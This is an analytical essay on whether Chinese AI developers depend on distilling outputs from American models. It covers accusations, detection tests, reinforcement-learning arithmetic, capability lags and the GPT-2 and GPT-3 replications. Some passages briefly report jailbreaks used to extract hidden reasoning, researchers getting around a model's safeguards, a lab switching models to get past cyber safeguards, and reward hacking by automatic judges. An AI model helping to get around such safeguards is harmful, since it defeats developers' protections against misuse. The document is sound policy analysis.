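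The agencies make all three claims, saying that the companies queried the American models, trained named models on the answers and, as a result, developed their models much faster and more cheaply. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is evidence of querying, but it doesn't show that the companies' models improved as a result. A company can gain little from a huge amount of data or a lot from very little, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with 1,000 traces. The agencies may have secret evidence that settles the matter, but readers of the advisory can't check whether they do.

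One part of the advisory can be checked against public dates. The agencies list twelve American models from which, they say, DeepSeek distilled data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve supposed teachers came out after that:

- Claude 3.7, in February 2025
- the previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the spring
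- Claude Sonnet 4, in May
- Grok 4, in July
- Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, in August
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September

DeepSeek cannot have used any of these to train the original R1 or V3, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared too late even for the period the agencies give. A charitable explanation is that the agencies used the two names for every version of the models, including the updates DeepSeek released during 2025. The mistake doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent, because it could have used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, to train the originals. But the list doesn't show which teacher contributed to which model, so it is poor evidence that R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, depended on a particular American release.

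### OpenAI's accusation and later reports

OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models, starting in the first week of July, and calls the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation". OpenAI linked a core part of the campaign to individuals associated with Moonshot.

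News reports made this sound more definite. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, summarised it as an accusation that Moonshot had used wide-scale distillation to improve its models. But OpenAI was unsure whether all the operators were a single actor, and it said the attempts were "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. OpenAI's post therefore supports the claim that the operators tried to query its models, but it does not establish that anyone trained a model on the outputs or improved one by doing so.

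Some of the evidence comes from people who neither compete with the accused companies nor work for the American government. In August The Stack reported on a paper by eight researchers suggesting that Moonshot might have obtained hidden reasoning from American models. The Stack said that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was also implicated.

A newer accusation concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in early September. In October the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on Astra's outputs to train their latest models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1-Flash launched on 17 October. According to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*, the story cites people with direct knowledge and says that both models benefited. The sources are anonymous, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot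 AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published logs, account records or training data to support them.

IBTimes UK adds that the companies reportedly turned to OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives an early estimate that these defences had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had earlier tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable 5, given up when Fable's safeguards got in the way, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model.

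Published Chinese documents provide better evidence of training, because the researchers describe their own work in them. For a November 2026 article, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A February 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan describes training a small model on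 GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several AI agents.

These papers leave little doubt that Chinese developers train on American outputs. But the models in them are research versions and smaller systems, and a university's fine-tuned copy of Qwen is not the kind of rival release that worries a leading developer. The claim that Kimi K3, DeepSeek's R1 and the main Qwen models were trained on American outputs still depends mainly on what the accusers say.

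### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. K3 has 2.7 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight language model available. Gordon reports that analysts had not expected China to produce a model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

K3 was near the frontier but probably not at it, and how close it came depends on the measure. According to Gordon, Moonshot claimed that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and substantially outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But CyberScoop quotes a statement on Moonshot's website that K3's overall performance still trails both models. K3 topped Arena's front-end coding leaderboard within 24 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. SCSP reports scores of 158 for K3 and 163 for Fable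 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks.

In the week after the release, Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5, on a large scale. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist". Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a sarcastic post that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote in reply. Xian wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in just 15 days.

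Xian was presumably counting from the day public access to Fable resumed. The American government had temporarily imposed export controls on it after researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards. Counting from the original launch gives 37 days, but Moonshot may have had no access for part of that time.

Either way, Xian has a point, because developers need months to pre-train a model of this size. Moonshot had almost certainly settled K3's design and done most of its pre-training before anyone outside Anthropic and its partners could use Fable. K3's gains from that work therefore did not come from Fable.

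Post-training is much faster, and Fable could have contributed to it. Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges between Moonshot and Claude over three months, or about 250,000 a day. If Moonshot had sent requests to Fable at that rate, it could have gathered 800,000 examples in a little over three days. DeepSeek used that many for the smaller models it distilled from R1. Moonshot would then have needed time to filter the data, train on it and test the result. The schedule would have been tight but possible, particularly if Moonshot already had the software from copying earlier models.

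Xian's reply is weakest on earlier models. Anthropic says Moonshot had already held more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude by February. The models whose outputs the agencies say Moonshot trained on include several older Claude models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. K3 could therefore have learned a good deal from older Claude models even if it learned almost nothing from Fable.

The evidence that Moonshot used Fable to train K3 is thin. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable data for this purpose, but they do not say how much or how they know. Anthropic, which should have the logs, wrote in the same month that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable. The only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's, and it says the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded in the ten-day period went to Opus, an older line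 of Claude models. OpenAI's evidence also adds little, because the campaign it described started at low volume in early July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after K3's release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

Several outside experts rejected the accusation at the time. Shen reports that they called it "political" and "reckless", complained that officials had not justified it, and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The copyright argument affects whether copying would be theft, not whether it happened. Others pointed to K3's technical innovations, which are more relevant here because a follower's own engineering could explain its progress instead.

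Kratsios also accused Moonshot of getting access to banned Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Thailand. If that is true, extra computing power explains some of K3's performance, and less of it needs to have come from Claude. SCSP warns that benchmark scores cannot separate Chinese engineering from gains due to distillation. It seems likely that Moonshot trained on some of Claude's outputs, but nobody has published an estimate of what K3 would have scored without them. A leader would need that estimate to decide whether K3 was a dependent release.

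### How China and the companies reply

China's commerce ministry responded to the advisory the next day. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson said that distillation is a common and neutral practice through which models learn from one another, and that American companies use it too. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms.

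Musk's testimony bears out the remark about American companies, but the defence that everybody does it fits awkwardly with the claim that the allegations are groundless. Officials on both sides had been less combative at meetings in Chengdu in July, according to the Reuters article in The Straits Times. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments.

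The companies have said less. Moonshot denied in July that it had created K3 by distillation. CyberScoop could not immediately reach DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax about Anthropic's February accusations, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot immediately answered Reuters about Astra. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters about its researchers' paper. A company may have legal or political reasons to keep quiet, so the lack of replies is weak evidence either way.

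DeepSeek wrote in the *DeepSeek-R1* paper that it had pre-trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic data. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model might have learned from them indirectly. The statement covers pre-training, whereas most of the accusations concern post-training. But it shows why distillation is hard to detect from the outside, since a model may resemble OpenAI's because of the web pages it was trained on, even if its developer never deliberately used OpenAI's outputs.

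### What tests on a finished model can show

Outsiders cannot inspect a follower's training data, but they can test the finished model. They can check whether it ever identifies itself as another company's model. For example, a model trained on Claude's replies may introduce itself as Claude if some of those replies mention the name. Outsiders can also ask the follower's model and the suspected teacher the same questions and measure how similar the responses are in style, structure and content.

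*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, a paper from the 2025 ACL conference on computational linguistics, used prompts designed to make models contradict facts about their own identity, and scored how closely different models' responses resembled one another. Most well-known models, open and closed, showed a high degree of distillation on these measures. The exceptions were Claude, Gemini and Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance.

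A model can fail both tests even if its developer never queried a rival. Since late 2022 people have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT's replies online, some of which mention OpenAI by name. Any developer that pre-trains on recent web pages takes in some of this text, and its model may then claim to be ChatGPT. Models may also resemble one another because they share training text or because their developers reward the same kind of polite, well-organised answer. As IBTimes UK notes, similar outputs alone do not establish that one company trained on another's.

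Another result in the ACL paper fits this explanation. Base models, which have only been pre-trained, scored higher for distillation than models that had also been post-trained. Developers do most of their deliberate copying of a rival's answers in post-training, so if the tests mainly detected that copying, one would expect the post-trained models to score higher. Perhaps the base models had learned from ChatGPT's text on the web, and post-training then taught the finished models their own names.

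Passing the tests also proves little, because a follower that wants to hide its source can delete every mention of Claude before training and rewrite the answers in another style.

The tests would be more informative if they took release dates into account. If a follower's new model resembled a teacher released six weeks earlier much more closely than it resembled that teacher's predecessor, web text would be an unlikely cause, because few of the new teacher's replies would have reached the web in time. MiniMax would be a good case for this comparison because it changed teachers suddenly. A positive result would be evidence that the follower trained on the teacher's outputs, but it would not show how much the follower's model had improved as a result.

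ChatGPT's replies on public web pages make the tests harder to interpret, but training on them can still weaken the "someone else will release it" argument. A follower whose model learned from those pages did nothing covert, yet it still benefited from OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT. OpenAI could not have prevented this by banning suspicious accounts, because ordinary customers had posted the replies.

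## How much of a follower's capability depends on copied outputs?

Opinions differ widely, because the answer requires comparing the follower's model with a hypothetical one that the follower would have built over the same months without the leader's outputs. The difference can be measured in capability or in time. Suppose a follower releases a model in July that scores 150 on some index of capability. Without the leader's outputs, the follower would have reached 146 in July and 150 in October. Copying therefore added four points, or saved three months. A leader deciding whether to hold back a model needs the figure in months.

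The follower's score does not show how much of its capability depends on copied outputs. Another company might also score 150 in July after hiring human experts and buying more chips, with no help from the leader. Scores may also overstate the ability of a model that learned by copying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that measures AI progress, warns that distilled models may do well on a particular set of tests but worse in general.

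### The case for heavy dependence

Anthropic claims that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models and that distillation can give competitors powerful capabilities in "a fraction of the time" that independent development would take. The second claim is counterfactual, but Anthropic doesn't say how large the fraction is. In a passage that CyberScoop quotes, the American security agencies go further and call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. However, distillation could be central to a company's strategy and still improve its models less than the company hoped.

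The companies' persistence is some evidence that copying helps. If Anthropic's account is right, they kept using resellers and fraudulent accounts after it banned them, so they presumably thought the outputs were worth the effort. But the outputs were cheap enough that a company would buy them even if they saved it only a few weeks.

Epoch AI offers a rough number. It begins with the fact that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and asks whether distillation could make up for such a gap. Its evidence is mixed:

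- Qwen models distilled from R1 reached scores on PhD-level science questions that would otherwise have taken several times more pre-training computation. On competition maths, the saving was a factor of a hundred or more.
- The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation among other techniques, so the sixfold saving is an upper bound.
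- OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. Even so, human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this that distillation lets a follower come very close to the frontier with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less.

How much time copying outputs saves a follower depends on how fast its computing power is growing. If that power triples every year, cutting the compute needed to a third saves a year. If it grows tenfold every year, the same cut saves just under six months. Both figures overstate the time saved, because they assume the cut applies to all of the model's training, and followers use copied outputs mainly in post-training.

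### The case for light dependence

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks people exaggerate the effect of distillation. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his response in Interconnects to Anthropic's February accusations, he wrote that he would not call distillation "a crucial factor" in the Chinese companies' post-training.

Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were "only scratching the surface" and would have a negligible effect on its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, the other two accused companies, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them MiniMax's. He accepted that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens.

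He also doubted that a follower could simply add a leader's outputs to its own training data, because some models' outputs make a student model worse and someone has to work out which data help. But Lambert said copying can bring a massive improvement in an area where the follower has not yet built its own training system, and help it catch up much faster there.

### What 150,000 exchanges amount to

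DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were a tiny amount of text compared with its pre-training data, but a substantial number compared with its fine-tuning examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company pre-trained the V3 base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. If each exchange contained 4,000 tokens, the exchanges came to 0.6 billion tokens, or about 0.004% of that total. But their number was equal to nearly a fifth of the roughly 800,000 fine-tuning examples that DeepSeek prepared for R1 and its smaller models.

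Given the figure of 0.004%, Claude's replies cannot have given DeepSeek's model much of its general knowledge. They could still have had a large effect on its reasoning, since Muennighoff and colleagues improved a model's reasoning with only 1,000 traces.

The comparison with the fine-tuning examples shows only that DeepSeek could have filled a sizeable part of such a set with Claude's replies, not that it did. R1 came out a year before Anthropic published its count, and some of the exchanges were requests to grade answers or rewrite replies on politically sensitive subjects.

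The result also depends on the assumed length of each exchange. At Lambert's upper figure of 25,000 tokens, the total would be 3.75 billion tokens, still only 0.025% of the pre-training data. But Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. The advisory's figure of "billions of tokens" since 2024, reported in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), is therefore compatible with a serious effect, even though it would be a tiny share of any large model's pre-training data.

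Anthropic's September count for DeepSeek was much higher, at 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days. At 4,000 tokens each, that is about 48 billion tokens, or 0.3% of V3's pre-training data. It is also 15 times as many exchanges as R1 had fine-tuning examples. Lambert's view that DeepSeek barely used Claude is therefore out of date, but his other reasons for doubting the effect don't depend on the count.

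### Does copied data only start the process?

The main argument that followers depend only lightly on copied outputs is that copied text mostly gets a model started on a new kind of problem, and reinforcement learning then brings most of the improvement. Without the leader's outputs, a follower could get its starting examples elsewhere at greater cost, for instance by paying experts to write them.

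The claim that copied text is mainly a starting point has good support. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written after Kimi K3 came out, Lambert says that developers use distillation mostly to introduce reasoning behaviour before reinforcement learning. A typical distillation set has around a million prompts, and much work remains after training on it. He expects copying to help most when a model enters a new domain where American companies are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

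A starting point can still matter a lot, as the arithmetic of reinforcement learning shows. In the method DeepSeek used for R1, the model makes 16 attempts at each question, and a program gives each attempt a reward, r. Leaving aside a separate reward for layout, r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then strengthens or weakens each attempt according to its "advantage":

A = (r − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16)

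If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the question.

Suppose that a model solves a certain kind of question only 0.5% of the time. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right is 1 − 0.995¹⁶, or about 8%, so most of the computation produces nothing to learn from. If training on copied solutions raises the success rate to 5%, the chance becomes 56%, so a small improvement in the model makes about seven times as many questions useful for training.

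The follower could get the same 56% without copying by having the original model attempt each question about 164 times, which takes ten times as much computation. The model would need fewer attempts as it improved. So in this example, a company can do without the leader's outputs if it has spare chips, but may otherwise have to wait.

### Can reinforcement learning bring the gains by itself?

DeepSeek came close to running the necessary experiment. Before R1, it trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from V3's base model and skipping the usual fine-tuning on example solutions. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. The only rewards were for correct answers and the required layout. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these results:

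| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The model started at 15.6% on AIME, so it gained more than 60 percentage points without post-training on anyone's reasoning traces. It was also ready no later than R1. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, doing without copied reasoning would have lowered its score on this maths test by about two points in January 2025 and caused no delay.

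R1-Zero was much worse at programming and ordinary requests, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. To make R1, DeepSeek added further training, beginning with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. These came from R1-Zero's correct solutions. People rewrote some of them in a natural style, V3 rewrote more, and people checked the results. So a developer can use its own model as the teacher. But R1's non-reasoning examples came partly from V3's fine-tuning data, whose origin is less clear.

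R1-Zero is also an imperfect test, because the web pages used to train its base model included answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek writes that the data contained so much maths and code that the base model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". This let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then favour the good ones. Some of that reasoning data may have come from ChatGPT. A cleaner experiment would start from a model pre-trained only on text from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

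The result may not apply to weaker followers, because V3 is a large model, with 671 billion parameters. With the much smaller Qwen model, DeepSeek got better results from distillation than from reinforcement learning alone. A company with a small model or few chips therefore seems to depend on a teacher more than DeepSeek did.

Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek says that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, so for these it had people create training examples and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. A leader's outputs may help a follower more in such areas.

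Reinforcement learning can also depend on the leader, whose model can supply the problems or grade the answers. Lambert thinks that using the strongest models as graders would be too expensive and give too little benefit, but he says that finding good prompts, especially ones with carefully designed environments, is often the hardest part of the work. If so, a follower that has Claude build its environments could depend on Claude quite heavily without copying any of its solutions.

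### Could human experts replace the teacher?

American developers pay specialists to write solutions and explain their reasoning, and Chinese companies could do the same. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that the data business has low barriers to entry, so Chinese suppliers would meet the demand. It also says that losing access to American models would be a "temporary setback" for some companies, and would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies with their own data.

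Suppose a follower needs 150,000 worked solutions, and an expert paid $50 an hour takes an hour to write each one. The solutions would cost $7.5 million, and 150 experts would need about six months to write them. If the leader charges $25 per million tokens, the follower can buy 150,000 solutions of 4,000 tokens each for $15,000 and have them within days. The experts cost 500 times as much, but a company that trains models near the frontier can afford $7.5 million, and by hiring 600 experts it could cut the wait to about six weeks. Harder problems would take longer, and the company would have to find people able to solve them.

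Human solutions may also be worse training material. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that they often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn. A mathematician writing up a proof, for example, doesn't usually record the approaches that failed. Experts' solutions would therefore be an imperfect substitute for traces from a leading model, although a follower that had trained something like R1-Zero could use that model's traces instead.

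Open-weight models are another possible substitute. Lambert reports that teams building open fine-tuning sets have had trouble using the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model is often a better teacher. He concludes that successful distillation may not depend on cutting-edge models.

This suggests that a strong follower without the leaders' outputs would mostly lose time and money. The delay would probably be longest in subjects that are new to it or where programs cannot check answers. Weaker followers might lose much more.

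### How far behind the followers are

A follower's lag is easier to measure. Most studies compare closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, with open-weight ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for comparing American leaders with Chinese followers. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that counting only Chinese open models hardly changed the results for the period since July 2024.

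The analysis measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. The gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily see. Developers of open models probably train towards the public tests, which would make followers look closer than they are. However, evaluators often run open models through outside providers to keep private questions secret, and faulty set-ups at those providers might exaggerate the private gap.

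The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured open models' cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In June 2026, on short tasks, the best open model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched ones released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives newer figures for cyber skills and for visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

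| Measure | Period or date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Overall capability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Cyber skills (AISI) | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
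| Cyber skills (AISI) | mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Visual reasoning (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The measures disagree about the trend. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed, whereas the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the overall gap had been growing since January 2025. The lag has also varied more in the past. On a set of machine-learning programming tasks, it took more than a year for an open model to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

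### Why a steady lag settles nothing

It is tempting to read a lag that stays at about four months as a sign of copying, as if the follower were on a tow rope. But two companies whose chips and research improve at the same rate would also stay the same distance apart. Suppose the leader's capability, L, rises by two points a month. A follower that depends entirely on the leader, with a delay of four months, has a capability at time t of

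F(t) = L(t − 4) = L(t) − 8

An independent follower that started eight points behind and also gains two points a month has exactly the same F(t).

We can tell a dependent follower from an independent one only when the leader's rate of improvement changes. If the leader stops improving, both followers gain eight points over the next four months and draw level with it. After that, the dependent follower stops and the independent one moves ahead. So even in this simple case, we couldn't tell them apart from a pause shorter than the four-month lag. Anthropic's six-week postponement is too short, and its followers could learn from OpenAI in the meantime. Real followers are also likely to be partly dependent, so they would slow down rather than stop.

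A sudden improvement by the leader also helps show whether a follower depends on copied outputs. A dependent follower should make a similar jump after the usual lag, while an independent one should keep improving at its old rate, unless something else, such as a new generation of chips, improves both.

### Natural experiments

Researchers could learn more from events that change a follower's access to the leader's outputs but not its engineers, chips or other data. If the leader cuts off access, researchers can compare a follower that relied on those outputs with one that did not. Suppose the first fell from five months behind the frontier to eight in the year after the cut-off, while the second fell from seven to eight. The second follower's extra month reflects conditions that probably affected both, such as a shortage of chips, so the cut-off set the first back by about two months.

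Anthropic's tighter defences against distillation might allow such a comparison, but DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly switched to OpenAI's models. The comparison would then measure the effect of losing one teacher model while another was available, which is smaller than the effect of losing them all. Researchers could still test Interconnected's prediction by checking whether Moonshot, an independent company, falls further behind than Alibaba.

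When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it hid the model's chain of thought from customers. If followers needed a leader's traces, the gap should have widened. But DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview on several benchmarks 4.3 months later, and *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap between open and closed models was at its smallest around then. This counts against heavy dependence on copied traces, but it isn't conclusive, because OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using jailbreaks to extract the hidden reasoning, according to Interconnects. The gap has since grown, and Google has also hidden Gemini's reasoning. Hidden reasoning need not be the cause, though, because over the same period American companies have been building huge data centres and export controls have limited China's supply of chips.

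Safeguards allow a third kind of test, because they prevent followers from copying outputs on some subjects but not others. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

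The testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards. Customers cannot do this, and Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. The Decoder therefore suggests that K3 may have learned general knowledge and programming from Claude's outputs but had few hacking examples to copy. If so, K3's weakness at hacking indicates how much copying helped it in other areas.

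The pattern fits, but there are other explanations. Moonshot may have put less work into hacking, or K3's strong general scores may be partly due to training towards public tests. Epoch AI's figures are another reason for doubt. Open models are 6–7 months behind on cyber skills, compared with four months for overall capability, but they are about as far behind in reasoning about furniture assembly, which no safeguard stops a follower from asking Claude about.

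## How do published methods help rivals catch up?

A follower can learn from the leader's papers without querying the leader's model. Banning suspicious accounts and hiding chains of thought make distillation harder, but they don't stop followers from using published methods. The follower still has to train its own model with its own chips, data and engineers.

### What a technical report gives a follower

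A detailed report describes the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network that holds the weights, and its training recipe. The recipe includes the order of the stages, the sources of the data and the hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training, such as how far each step may change the weights. Developers find good settings through trial runs, and a reader who gets them from the report can skip many of those runs.

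A report can also show how much computing power a follower needs. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a rule for balancing the size of a model against the amount of training text. Ben Cottier estimates in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) that following this rule cuts the computing power needed to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to about a third.

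Some reports also list approaches that failed. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises two that DeepSeek gave up early in its work on R1. In the first, DeepSeek rewarded the model for each step of a solution rather than for the final answer. It found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct, and the automatic judges were prone to reward hacking. In the second, it searched through many branching continuations of a solution, but dropped this partly because the model that guides such a search is hard to train. A follower that read DeepSeek's report in January 2025 could avoid both approaches, or at least know which problems to solve first. Avoiding them carries some risk, since an approach that failed for DeepSeek might work for a company with more chips or a better idea.

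### Outsiders rebuild GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. It published a paper on the model but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the other three in May, August and November.

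By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind more than five times as large. Nobody had yet released a full-size replica to the public.

Two master's students at Brown University soon replicated GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience with language models and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and that Google provided computing power. The students adapted the code of Grover, a GPT-2-style model from other researchers, and kept most of its settings, so part of what they needed came from another team following OpenAI.

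OpenAI's paper gave few details of how the company had cleaned its training text, and its researchers did not answer the students' questions. The students collected web pages that Reddit users had recommended, as OpenAI had, and devised their own filters. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried, so the missing details made some extra work for them but did not stop them. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a first-hand account of another attempt in 2019, describes documentation for Google's AI chips so confusing that the writer had to solve many problems by trial and error.

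Solaiman and colleagues use a version of the "someone else will release it" argument to explain why OpenAI could not rely on secrecy. They write that because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released a smaller version, "motivated actors can still replicate results" even if the company withheld the full model. The Brown group similarly defended its own release by arguing that many other people could do the same.

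OpenAI's argument was probably right by November 2019, because OpenAI could not withdraw the paper. But the replicas it expected were partly dependent releases, because its paper had made them easier to build. If OpenAI had used the same argument in February to justify publishing the paper, it would have been treating a consequence of publication as a reason to publish.

Withholding the model still kept a full-size version from the public for at least six months, even though the paper was available throughout. Some followers also copied OpenAI's caution. AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own model, pointing out that it was about the size of the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich who had replicated GPT-2, planned to publish his model but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. But when OpenAI released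 the full GPT-2, it noted that others had released larger language models since August.

### What slowed the followers of GPT-3

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was much harder to copy. OpenAI published a paper on it in May 2020 and later offered access through an API, but did not release the weights. To study how other developers caught up, Cottier examined nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts through interviews or email. For each model he recorded when the developer finished it, what it cost, how many people worked on it and what they published. Many of his figures are estimates, and he warns that they draw on a small number of cases.

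DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not publish its results for another year. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, published in May 2022 after 23 months. It scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, and Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights. A rival therefore had a finished model within seven months, but people who wanted the weights of a comparable model waited almost two years.

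Cottier thinks computing power was the main obstacle and expertise the second. He estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on GPT-3's final training run and $49 million on the whole project, including experiments and failed runs. Meta's final run cost about $1.7 million and its whole project about $6 million. Part of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used. Better chips help all developers, and Meta would have had these whatever OpenAI published, so this part of the saving isn't evidence that Meta depended on OpenAI. Public research and software also made the work easier.

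A follower could partly make up for weak staff with money. Cottier estimated that a developer with about $2 million for computing would have needed talent and equipment found only at the top three to seven laboratories. With $10 million, it could afford more mistakes and might manage with about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training large models.

Cottier also estimated how publication affected the followers' work. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, tried to replicate GPT-3 but got only as far as the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B.

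| Information | Estimated effect | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's published settings | Saved EleutherAI 1 month | 0 to 3 months |
| Lack of public training code | Delayed EleutherAI by 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Lack of public training code | Delayed Meta by 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Lack of a large public dataset and the code to prepare one | Delayed EleutherAI by 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
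| Publication of all settings for a GPT-3-like model | Saves a replicator 8% of computing costs | 1% to 20% |

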